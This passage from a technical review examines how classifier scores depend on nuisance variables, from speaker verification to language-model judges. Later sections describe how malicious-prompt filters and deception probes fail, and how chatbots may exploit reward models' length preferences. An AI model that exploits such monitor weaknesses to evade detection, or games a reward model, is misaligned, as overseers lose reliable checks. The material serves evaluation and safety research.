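We can't tell from the published figures whether this happened. The error rate would be the same if the scores of the hardest different-speaker pairs had a standard deviation of about 0.165 instead of 0.111 and an unchanged mean. This wider spread is plausible because, in the work on face impostors by Phillips and colleagues, a change of conditions usually widened the distribution of scores as well as shifting it. Histograms of the scores for each kind of pair would settle the question.

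Gender and country therefore matter little for mean scores, but they do matter for errors. Gender affects errors more than country does, although their coefficients are almost equal. An evaluator who trusted the coefficients and tested with impostors of the other gender would understate the error rate for same-gender impostors from the same country by a factor of three.

A regression can allow for this if the analyst estimates a separate spread for each kind of pair, or uses quantile regression to model a high percentile of the different-speaker scores instead of their mean.

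### Effects that don't add up

The speaker-verification equation adds the effects of gender and country, but the observed error rates suggest that it also needs a term for their combination. Under the normal model, an EER of 0.69% corresponds to a gap of 4.93 standard deviations between the classes. Matching the country shrinks the gap by 0.13, and matching the gender shrinks it by 0.63. If these effects added up, matching both would leave a gap of 4.16 and an EER of 1.9%, but the observed EER is 2.63%. One possible reason is that people from the same country often share an accent, which brings two voices close together only if they are already similar in pitch.

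Adding the product of two variables to the equation would capture their interaction. But the number of products grows quickly (ten nuisance variables have 45 pairs), and some combinations will have few test items. *InterBias-SV* reports small average departures from additivity for other conditions, but this doesn't guarantee that the effects of a particular pair of variables are additive.

### What the goodness of fit includes

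Sahidullah and colleagues report a conditional R² of 0.88 for speaker verification and between 0.78 and 0.85 for anti-spoofing. These figures look like strong evidence that the nuisance variables explain the scores, but conditional R² is

(V_fixed + V_random) / (V_fixed + V_random + V_residual),

where each V is the variance in the scores that comes from that part of the equation. The fixed part includes the label, and the random part includes differences between speakers and attack types. Any classifier that separates the classes well will have a high conditional R², whatever its scores owe to nuisance variables.

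In the speaker-verification test, half the pairs are positives, so the class gap contributes a variance of 0.534²/4 = 0.071. The speaker effect adds 0.001 and the residual 0.011. A model with these three terms and no nuisance variables would have a conditional R² of 0.87, almost the same as the published 0.88.

The anti-spoofing figure is even less informative about noise. For the older detector, the published variances and the class sizes in the test set give this breakdown of the scores when the nuisance variable is the signal-to-noise ratio:

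| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Attack type | 71% |
| Label | 6% |
| Speaker | 1% |
| Noise, through the two slopes | less than 1% |
| Residual | 22% |

The first three rows alone add up to the published 0.78. An analyst can measure how much a nuisance variable explains by fitting the model with and without it and reporting the difference in R², much as added value compares two ROC curves.

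### Scores standardised one test at a time

In the experiments with planted noise and compression, Sahidullah and colleagues rescaled the scores of each configuration to a mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 before the regression. Some rescaling is reasonable, because detectors trained on different data may produce scores on different scales. But this rescaling also removes any shift that affects a whole test set.

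In the earlier bank example, a new telephone line added 1 to every score, and half of all synthetic voices then passed the old threshold. After rescaling, the scores from the two lines are identical, so the regression estimates an effect of zero for the line.

Rescaling also squeezes large gaps, because the standard deviation of the pooled scores includes the gap itself. If the classes are D within-class standard deviations apart and a share p of the items is positive, the rescaled gap is

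D / √(1 + p(1 − p)D²).

In the ASVspoof 2019 test p is 0.103, so a gap of 2 (an EER of 15.9%) becomes 1.71 and a gap of 6 (an EER of about 0.1%) becomes 2.88. No rescaled gap can exceed 3.29, however good the detector is. When only the test data change, the same detector scores every version, so the analyst can avoid both problems by rescaling all the scores with the mean and standard deviation from the unaltered test.

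### Unrecorded and overlapping variables

A coefficient also absorbs the effects of variables that are missing from the equation. If the true effect of a recorded variable is β, and a missing variable has an effect of γ and rises on average by δ when the recorded one rises by 1, then the regression estimates

β + γδ.

Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. Suppose that sharing a country has no direct effect on the speaker-verification scores, but that 80% of pairs from one country speak the same language, compared with 30% of other pairs. If a shared language adds 0.022 to the score, a regression without language gives a shared country a coefficient of 0.022 × 0.5 = 0.011, which is the published value. The coefficient of 0.171 for a shared video may likewise combine the effects of the microphone, the room and the speaker's mood that day. Sahidullah and colleagues suggest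 that the large residual variance may reflect the environment or the speaker's age, neither of which is in their equation.

A simulation in *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that it helps to put every recorded variable into one regression. The researchers trained networks on simple images they had generated, so they knew that only 15 of 100 variables influenced the networks. Methods that assess one variable at a time overrated irrelevant variables that were correlated with relevant ones. At a correlation of 0.6, they gave these variables 8 to 16 times as much importance as uncorrelated ones. Partial R², which measures what a variable adds to a regression that already contains all the others, did not have this problem.

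A regression can't determine how much each of two variables contributes when they almost always occur together, such as gender and pitch in voices. ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, handles such cases by convention, assigning the shared contribution to whichever variable contributes more. This keeps the list of influential variables short, but a variable with a real influence can drop off the list if it overlaps with a stronger one.

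ICON divides up the activity inside a network's layers. In the simulation, it was clearly more accurate there than the alternatives, with an error of 0.22 in the next-to-last layer against 0.39 for partial R² (0 is perfect). For the output score, partial R² did slightly better (0.14 against 0.15). An analyst who has only the scores therefore loses little by using ordinary multiple regression, at least for linear effects of recorded variables.

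### The case for a simple equation

Sahidullah and colleagues anticipate the objection that a linear equation can't describe the output of a deep neural network. Researchers have extended mixed-effects models with neural networks to capture more complicated relationships. Sahidullah and colleagues prefer the simple version because people have to understand the explanation.

Their other argument is that the scores and labels are enough to compute the common performance measures. That is a good reason to analyse scores, but it doesn't justify summarising them by their means. The EER depends on the whole distribution of scores in both classes, and a few means with one pooled spread aren't enough to recover it. The argument from simplicity is stronger. The speaker-verification model has five coefficients and two standard deviations, so a reader can work out by hand what it implies and see where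 it fails. A neural network fitted to the same scores might predict the error rates better, but it would be harder to check.

The limitations they list are different. They studied only two-class problems, and suggest splitting problems with more classes into several two-class ones. They changed the properties of recordings, but not the share of positives. Their method relies on the relevant metadata having been recorded, and it identifies shortcuts but doesn't prevent them. Their findings agree with earlier work, but they note that most of that work used the same two datasets, so the agreement may reflect the choice of data.

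### Comparing heat maps

A regression on scores can't locate a cue in the input. Attribution methods try to do this by estimating how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Grad-CAM, a common method for images, estimates this from how sensitive the output is to activity in a late layer of the network, and displays the result as a heat map. People usually inspect these maps one image at a time, which doesn't help if they can't see the cue. For example, neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't.

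Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, turn heat maps into a statistic for a whole dataset. Their method, OSCAR, tests whether a network relies on a particular attribute, such as sex:

1. Train two networks to compare with the audited one. The reference network learns the same task from data in which the attribute is balanced across the labels, and the attribute network learns to predict the attribute.
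2. Divide every test image into regions. For each network, rank the regions by their average attribution.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all the images, which gives one profile per network.
4. Regress the profiles of the audited network and the attribute network on the reference profile, and correlate what is left over.

A high correlation means that the audited network departs from the reference network in the direction of the attribute network. Achara and colleagues measured this correlation for hair colour and gender in photographs of celebrities (CelebA), fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays (CheXpert), and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. In the first two collections, they trained the audited network on 9,950 images that followed the shortcut and 50 that didn't. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three collections. When they raised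 the share of images that didn't follow the shortcut to 40%, the correlation became negative for the photographs and fell to about zero for the X-rays.

A regression on scores is better than a probe at distinguishing information a network uses from information it only encodes. A probe, a simple model that predicted gender from a network's internal representation, reached an AUC of 0.982 on the most biased CelebA network and 0.972 on the balanced reference network. The AUCs were nearly equal even though the biased network was far less accurate on the rare combinations of hair colour and gender.

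Achara and colleagues also used the map of suspect regions to change the audited network. They reduced the weight of those regions just before the network's final step and increased the weight of regions related to the task. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and attribute.

| Network and images | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
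| ResNet50, photographs | 20.8% | 74.8% |
| InceptionV3, photographs | 17.2% | 38.0% |
| ResNet50, X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% |
| InceptionV3, X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% |

Shuffled maps left the first figure at 21.1% on average. For the photographs, this is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that those regions affect the network's decisions. The maps helped little with the X-rays. Achara and colleagues suggest that the signs of fluid appear in different places in different patients, so a single map can't direct the network to them.

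OSCAR needs aligned images, so that a region shows the same thing in each. It also needs labels for the suspected attribute and enough data to train two more networks, and it depends on the quality of the heat maps. Its p-values are probably too small, because the test shuffles regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions of a Grad-CAM map have similar values. Two networks may also use different information from the same region, since a face contains cues to both hair colour and gender.

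Because OSCAR produces one result for the whole dataset, it can miss a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses this by sorting images into groups with similar patterns of shortcut and task contributions. Some small groups contained a large share of the test errors, so an auditor could start with those.

A heat map may also highlight a place that no longer controls the prediction. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared each image with a copy that lacked one cue, such as the background behind a bird. At each layer of the network, they replaced the activity at the cue's location with the activity from the copy. In early layers, this undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction. In later layers it often didn't, because information about the cue had spread to other locations. There is also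 no standard layer to inspect instead, since *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning is spread through the whole network and varies with the dataset and the network's design.

### Putting a name to the cue

An auditor who knows where a network is sensitive may still not know what it has detected. Concept-based methods describe a network's behaviour in terms that people understand, such as "ruler" or "skin marking". Kumar (2026) warns in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* that any fixed list of concepts may bias the explanation and omit important parts of what the model computes, which is another form of omitted-variable bias.

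ICON works from a fixed list but also reports how much of a layer's variance the list doesn't explain. Rane and colleagues pasted the outline of a microscope lens into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images in different versions of a skin image dataset, and trained a network on each version. The importance of the lens for the output rose from about 0% to 43%. They also audited the network that had never seen the lens in training, using images where lens and melanoma had a correlation of up to 0.94. ICON gave the lens an importance of less than 1%, while a linear probe gave it up to 12%.

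They then turned to brain scans, where nobody knows the right answer. A network identified binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When the network was retrained on a sex-balanced subsample, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's result, although the smaller training set may account for part of the drop. For a network that predicts a person's age, ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the output to age and left 22% unexplained. Rane and colleagues can't tell whether the unexplained part comes from variables missing from their list or from non-linear effects. They recommend using a separate test to confirm any concept ICON identifies.

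Other methods find the concepts without being given a list. *Representation Is Not Reliance* (ICML 2026) applies automatic concept discovery to an image classifier trained on data with a shortcut. The discovered patterns predicted the label while the test data contained the shortcut, but not when the data changed. The same patterns were present in a model trained without the bias, and predicted the label again when the researchers restored the shortcut. Weakening the patterns changed how much the predictions relied on them. The work used one benchmark built for studying such correlations. The shortcut was known to exist, which made the task easier than auditing a model with no known flaw.

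In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) name the concepts in plain English and need access only to the classifier's inputs and outputs. They silence parts of a clip to find which tenths of a second affect the classifier's output most. Six audio-language models describe those moments, and a text model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five concepts. A concept counts only if at least three of the six models support it.

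They tested this on five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips that all contained the second sound and another on clips without it. The table gives the recall, averaged over the target class and all other clips, for the classifiers trained with the second sound.

| Target and second sound | Test clips with the second sound | Test clips without it | Concept that reveals the second sound |
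|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

Bolaños and colleagues conclude that the first four classifiers had learned shortcuts and that the method clearly identified three of them. It also gave no false alarm for the dog classifier. The evidence for the bird classifier is weaker than it looks, because the two sets of test clips contain different birds. The classifier trained without wind also scored higher on the windy clips (0.845 against 0.762), so about half of the drop from 0.889 to 0.713 may reflect harder clips. For liquid, the classifier trained without speech scored 0.829 on both sets, so clip difficulty can't explain the drop.

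The language models also make mistakes, such as describing applause as an explosion and a small dog's bark as sneezing. Requiring three of them to agree doesn't remove errors they share. Some concepts are also ambiguous. The applause classifier trained without laughter produced the concepts "beep" and "crowd noise", and Bolaños and colleagues traced the beeps to music that their editing had cut off abruptly. Crowd noise was present in most of the applause clips, and it may be a fair sign of applause rather than a shortcut.

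## Do the scores of language-model judges and prompt filters depend on nuisance variables?

Developers use language models as judges, which pick the better of two answers to the same question. They also use filters that flag malicious prompts before a chatbot acts on them. An analyst can study the scores of both in the same way as those of a speech detector. For a judge, each item is a pair of answers, much like a pair of recordings in speaker verification, and the score is the probability that one of them is better. The nuisance variable can then be a difference between the answers, such as a difference in length. A reward model is similar to a judge but scores one answer at a time. Developers train chatbots to earn high scores from it, so a chatbot can pick up any habit that the reward model wrongly rewards.

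### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The AlpacaEval benchmark ranks chatbots with a language-model judge. The chatbot under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, respond to the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge and gives the probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that one extra line in the prompt could change the win rate a great deal. GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9% against its own ordinary answers when they told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for length, they modelled the judge's preference as

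P(chatbot preferred) = logistic(θ + φ·tanh(Δ/σ) + ψ·γ),

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability. The terms are:

- θ, how much better the chatbot is than the baseline
- Δ, the length of the chatbot's answer minus that of the baseline's, and σ, the standard deviation of this difference
- φ, how strongly length sways the judge when it compares these two models
- γ, the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ, how much the chatbot's advantage depends on it.

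The tanh function levels off, so extra length has little effect once one answer is already much longer. Dubois and colleagues then calculate the corrected win rate in four steps:

1. Fit one regression to all the chatbots on the leaderboard to estimate the difficulty of each instruction.
2. For each chatbot separately, estimate θ, φ and ψ from the judge's verdicts on its answers.
3. Set Δ to 0, which removes the length term, and compute the predicted probability for each instruction.
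4. Average these probabilities.

Suppose that θ is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the chatbot's answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and difficulty has no effect. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, so the model predicts a win rate of logistic(0.21), or 55%. Without the length term, the win rate is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the chatbot appeared to beat the baseline only because its answers were longer.

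| Win rate in percent | Original, concise | Original, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |

The correction removed most of the effect for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral. For the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the gap between concise and detailed answers fell only from 14 and 15 points to 12 for both. The remaining gap may be an effect of length that the equation doesn't correct for, or the detailed answers may be better.

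Dubois and colleagues compared the corrected ranking with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers. The correction raised the rank correlation across 38 chatbots from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is only moderate (p = 0.07). The score of Claude 3 Opus, which wrote fairly short answers, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, while that of an open model whose answers were nearly twice as long fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The open models that lost the most places had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits the suspicion that their developers had, perhaps unintentionally, exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

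If a chatbot's short answers are also its bad ones, the regression attributes part of the difference in quality to length, through φ. This is the omitted-variable bias described earlier. Dubois and colleagues tested an extreme case by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. These answers had an original win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled rate of 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the original. A simple form of covariate adjustment, which averages the win rates for longer and for shorter answers, was far more vulnerable to this manipulation, because one of the two groups may contain very few answers.

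### Newer judges penalise padding

By 2026, several reward models favored shorter answers, reversing the usual preference for longer ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with three answers each: a wrong one of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. A model that ignores length should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded, but none of the five did. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short and much better when it was padded. Several newer models did worse when it was padded, sometimes ranking the short wrong answer above the long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and may have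 overcorrected. If the padding also introduced mistakes, part of the penalty was justified.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether seven language-model judges changed their verdicts after alterations that should not matter. A judge may give a different verdict when it sees the same prompt again, so they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed with the alteration. The table gives this difference in verdicts per 100. Padding means redundant words, and the last column covers four emotional tones, applied to either answer.

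| Judge | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer | Answers in reverse order | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 | 37 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | 21 | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 | 3 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 | 3 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 | 6 | 35 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it was padded. The five judges from 2026 chose it less often, although they were prompted to ignore length. An earlier benchmark, CALM, had padded only the worse answer. A judge biased against padding already rejects that answer, so its verdict doesn't change and the test misses the bias. Lukassen and colleagues therefore recommend applying each change to the answer where it could change the verdict, or to both answers.

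The direction of the effect also varies between judges released at about the same time. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred answers with added filler, a Claude model preferred the shorter answers, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A correction estimated for one judge may therefore make another judge worse.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. For four of the changes, on 19% to 24% of the prompts, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 but its verdict stayed the same. The verdict changed about as often. In a logistic mixed model, each additional 0.1 of confidence in the original verdict roughly halved the odds that the verdict would change.

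The share of answers classed as misaligned can also depend on whether a rating exactly at the threshold counts. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, had judges rate from 0 to 100 how well a chatbot's answers agreed with human values, and counted low ratings as misaligned. For one set of answers, the misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a rating at the threshold counted. For another chatbot's answers, counting a rating of exactly 30 as misaligned raised the share from 26.9% to 42.0%, because the judge often gave that rating. When they averaged all the ratings the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, the share was 32.7% under either rule.

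### Formatting that agrees or conflicts with quality

Software can measure many nuisance variables directly from a text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks, bold-text symbols and the words an answer shares with the question.

Other researchers build test sets in which style conflicts with quality. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, for which a language model rewrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. The more elaborate style belongs to the better answer in the easy pairs and to the worse answer in the hard pairs. These pairs are the intensified and inverted configurations of the noise experiments, applied to text. A reward model that follows style should therefore do well only on the easy pairs. *BiasReducer*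 (2026) collects such conflicts from real votes. In each of its 1,000 pairs, people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models rely on several correlated surface features, each of which carries some information about quality. Penalising one of them may not be enough, because training can then push a chatbot towards the others.

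### Malicious-prompt filters and their source datasets

Researchers usually build the training data for prompt filters by pooling public datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pools 18 of them, totaling 105,000 prompts, of which 47% are malicious. Its filters are probes on the activations of a language model as it processes a prompt.

Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random, so the training and test sets contain prompts from the same sources. Fomin then held out one dataset at a time, trained on the others, and tested on the held-out dataset.

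| Language model | AUC, random split | AUC, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A logistic regression on features of Llama's activations identified the source dataset for 96.6% of the prompts, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18. The source also predicts most of the labels. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. Based on the published counts, ranking prompts using only their dataset's share of malicious prompts gives an AUC of 0.97. The probe's AUC of 0.996 on a random split is therefore weak evidence that it detects malice.

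However, the fall to 0.912 doesn't prove that the probe relied on the source. Fomin identified 14 features whose weight depended heavily on which datasets were in the training data. Removing them lowered the average AUC only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the fall. Holding out a dataset can also remove a kind of attack from the training data, so unfamiliar content may explain part of the loss. When Fomin held out both collections of direct harmful requests together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

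Another problem with the pooled AUC is that each held-out dataset gets its scores from a different probe, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets. Pooling such scores can understate the AUC, as in the two-site example with equal shares of positives. But the probes' performance also varied, with the AUC within a dataset ranging from 0.655 to 0.994 among the six datasets with both kinds of prompt.

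Fomin also tried to remove information about the source from Llama's activations. Deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered held-out accuracy by 1.75 percentage points on average, but accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. Deleting random directions had almost no effect. Some information that identifies the source therefore also helps to identify malicious prompts, and Fomin found no standard method that separated the two.

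Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, investigated which features such probes depend on. Their probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they had trained on. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the same task, so recognising the wording is enough for a high score. Probes trained on a single malicious dataset caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unseen malicious collections. Accuracy may have fallen further than in Fomin's study because the training data were narrower, although the two studies also used different measures.

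Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded them, the false alarm rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of ordinary questions that contained alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes were responding partly to the form of a request and partly to its vocabulary.

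### Probes meant to detect deception

Some researchers hope to catch a language model lying by training a probe on its activations. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one probe on a model told to be truthful or to lie about facts, and another on a model playing characters with a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues tested both probes on responses that contained falsehoods or a scripted lie, but where the model was not trying to mislead anyone.

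When the model was openly sarcastic, played a game of giving only wrong answers, or recited an actor's scripted lie, both probes raised false alarms 87% to 100% of the time. When it spoke as a visiting alien, paraphrased a character's lie, or translated one into Spanish, the false alarm rate was below 36%. When it spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe flagged it 96% of the time and the other probe 4%.

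Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes detect role-play, false statements or talk about deception rather than the intent to deceive. The results don't show which of these cues matters most. The recitals and the translations both started from the lies of role-played characters, but the probes reacted strongly only to the recitals, so false content alone can't explain the alarms. The translations also differed in language and often included added comments. The probe trained on instructed lies learned from unfinished sentences but was tested on whole responses, which may account for some of its errors. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes and one family of models.

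*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes. The design of the system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives) explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked, much more than the training data or the layer the probe read. The best single probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper bound, because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. These results suggest that different probes detect different properties of a text, several of which are called deception.

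### When length or tone is part of the meaning

An evaluator can swap the order of two answers without changing their wording. Lukassen and colleagues asked the typed decision models about each pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities, so the average does not depend on order. Length is harder to separate from content, because extra words may be filler or useful information, so a good judge cannot ignore every difference in length. *Judging the Judges* tested both cases. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one had been cut off, all the judges usually chose the longer one, with accuracies between 0.88 and 1.00.

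Changing an answer's tone can also change its quality. In the test of emotional tone, the two original answers were both correct and differed mainly in clarity, so an angry or fearful rewrite of the better one could make it less clear than the other. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that the effect depended largely on the particular rewrite. The 2026 judges often rejected an answer after the researchers added an invented citation, but Lukassen and colleagues point out that some of these citations were implausible, so rejecting them may have been sound judgment. Human ratings of the altered answers would help to show whether the judges were responding to real differences in quality.

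Human ratings are an imperfect standard because they can also depend on length. AlpacaEval originally didn't control for length because people, like the model judges, tended to prefer longer answers. One way around this is to look only at pairs that people rated as equally good, which holds the label fixed, as in a test of independence within each class. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this for models that judge spoken answers, and all of them preferred the longer one. The overall ranking of systems barely changed, because only about 20% of the pairs were ties and the preference didn't favour any particular system.

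It is often easier to change a text's meaning and keep its surface than to do the reverse. Wang and colleagues did this by making harmless copies of malicious prompts, which should change the output of a classifier that follows meaning. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges in the same way, using versions of the better answer in which GPT-4 Turbo had ruined the reasoning but kept the final result. After allowing for chance, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to react to the change in 35 of 100 cases, and the 2026 judges did so in 2 to 10. The test was easy because the instructions asked for completely illogical reasoning. For example, one rewritten solution used unicorn horns to calculate the price of a magazine.

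## When is an error rate enough, and what should be reported with it?

Every tool described so far needs something besides scores and labels, such as metadata, edited inputs or an assumption about cause and effect. An error rate needs only a labelled test set, and many people who buy or run a classifier have good reason to want only that rate.

### The case for error rates alone

A classifier's errors cost its users money. Suppose a bank receives a million calls a year, 1,000 of them from impostors. Turning away a customer costs $5 in staff time, and letting in an impostor costs $2,000. The bank is choosing between two voice-checking systems and knows how each performs at the threshold it would use.

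| | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Customers turned away | Impostors let in | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1% | 1% | 9,990 | 10 | $69,950 |
| System B | 2% | 0.5% | 19,980 | 5 | $109,900 |

System A is cheaper, but if each fraud cost $20,000, system B would be, at $199,900 against $249,950 for system A. The bank can choose between them if it knows the two error rates, the share of impostors and two prices, even if it doesn't know which features of a call either system uses.

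Unlike raw scores, error rates also put all systems on one scale. Sahidullah and colleagues argue against relying on error rates, but they agree that an error rate is an objective and repeatable measurement for a particular model and dataset.

### Cues that persist

Relying on a cue other than the voice can help if the cue is still present when the system is used. Most customers call their bank from their own phones, so a system that responds partly to the phone may make fewer mistakes.

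Suppose the voice score separates customers from impostors by 4 standard deviations under the normal model, and the phone score separates customers on their usual phones from everyone else by 3. If the two scores are independent, their best weighted sum (0.8 × voice + 0.6 × phone) separates customers from impostors by √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the EER falls from 2.3% to 0.6%. Voice contributes 3.2 of this gap and phone 1.8. A customer with a new phone loses the 1.8, and so scores on average only 0.7 above a threshold set halfway, at 2.5.

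| Caller | Wrong decisions, voice only | Wrong decisions, voice and phone |
|---|---|---|
| Customer on the usual phone | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Customer on a new phone | 2.3% | 24.2% |
| Impostor on another phone | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Impostor on the customer's phone | 2.3% | 24.2% |

The combined system misses fewer customers as long as under 7% of their calls come from new phones, and it lets in fewer impostors as long as under 7% of them call from the customer's phone.

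Sahidullah and colleagues reply that research should produce knowledge that holds without such cues. This is convincing for a scientific paper, since a paper that reports 0.6% for the combined system has not shown that its method compares voices better than a method with an EER of 2.3%. It is less convincing for the bank, because a test of only hard pairs would overstate the errors of a service that also handles easy ones.

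### Matching the test to the conditions of use

Whether the bank can rely on the 0.6% error rate depends on how closely its test calls resemble its future calls. Sahidullah and colleagues expect an error rate to hold on new data only if those data follow the same distribution as the test data.

The bank can check part of this from its own records. If 20 of 1,000 recent customer calls came from new phones, the true share is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%, well under the 7% limit. Impostors are harder to check, because a random sample of 1,000 calls will contain only about one impostor and the bank may never learn which frauds succeeded. Fraudsters can also start stealing phones once they discover that it helps. The bank could therefore use its records to show that the phone cue makes the service more convenient, but not that it makes it more secure.

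The number of test cases also matters. If a system makes no mistakes on n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. It takes about 300 cases without an error to rule out a rate above 1% at that confidence level.

ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), an international standard for testing systems that recognise people by face, voice or similar traits, describes a trade-off between internal and external validity. A tightly controlled test has high internal validity, so the tester can attribute a difference in performance to a particular factor. A test of a system in operation has high external validity, so its results are a better guide to real use, but uncontrolled variation makes causes harder to identify. The standard requires testers to report any difference between the test and the planned operating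 conditions.

A test that once matched the conditions of use may stop matching them. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, warned in draft guidance from January 2025 that the equipment supplying a classifier's inputs may change without users noticing. A hospital that buys a new scanner may need to test its classifier again. If the correct diagnoses arrive months later, or never, staff can still compare recorded variables, such as the share of portable X-rays, with those in the test set. A mismatch is an early warning that the error rate may have changed, though it can also change when these variables match.

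An error rate is enough to choose a system if the test cases are a recent random sample from the conditions in which the system will run and nobody gains by removing the cue it relies on. It is not enough to support a claim about what a method has learned, or to choose a system that will move to another hospital or face people trying to fool it.

### Deciding what counts as a nuisance

These checks require someone to decide first which variables are nuisances. Sahidullah and colleagues expect that a fully automatic method would need additional, stronger assumptions.

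Age is a difficult case in medicine. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives reporting guidelines for models that predict a diagnosis or a future illness. Its glossary uses age as an example of both a predictor and an attribute by which a fair model does not discriminate.

Which AUC to report depends partly on how the score will be used. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that being old doubles the odds. An older patient's odds should then be 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. If a scan classifier has already allowed for age and a doctor allows for it again, the odds become 4 to 9, or 31%. For this doctor, age is a nuisance variable, so the covariate-adjusted AUC is the relevant figure. If the score alone decides who gets a follow-up appointment, leaving age out would make the predictions worse, so the ordinary AUC is more relevant.

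A dataset can also exaggerate a real association. If a study recruited its healthy volunteers from universities and its patients from nursing homes, age would predict the disease far better than it does in a clinic. An analyst can estimate how much of the association is real and how much is dataset bias by comparing disease rates by age in the dataset with those in the general population.

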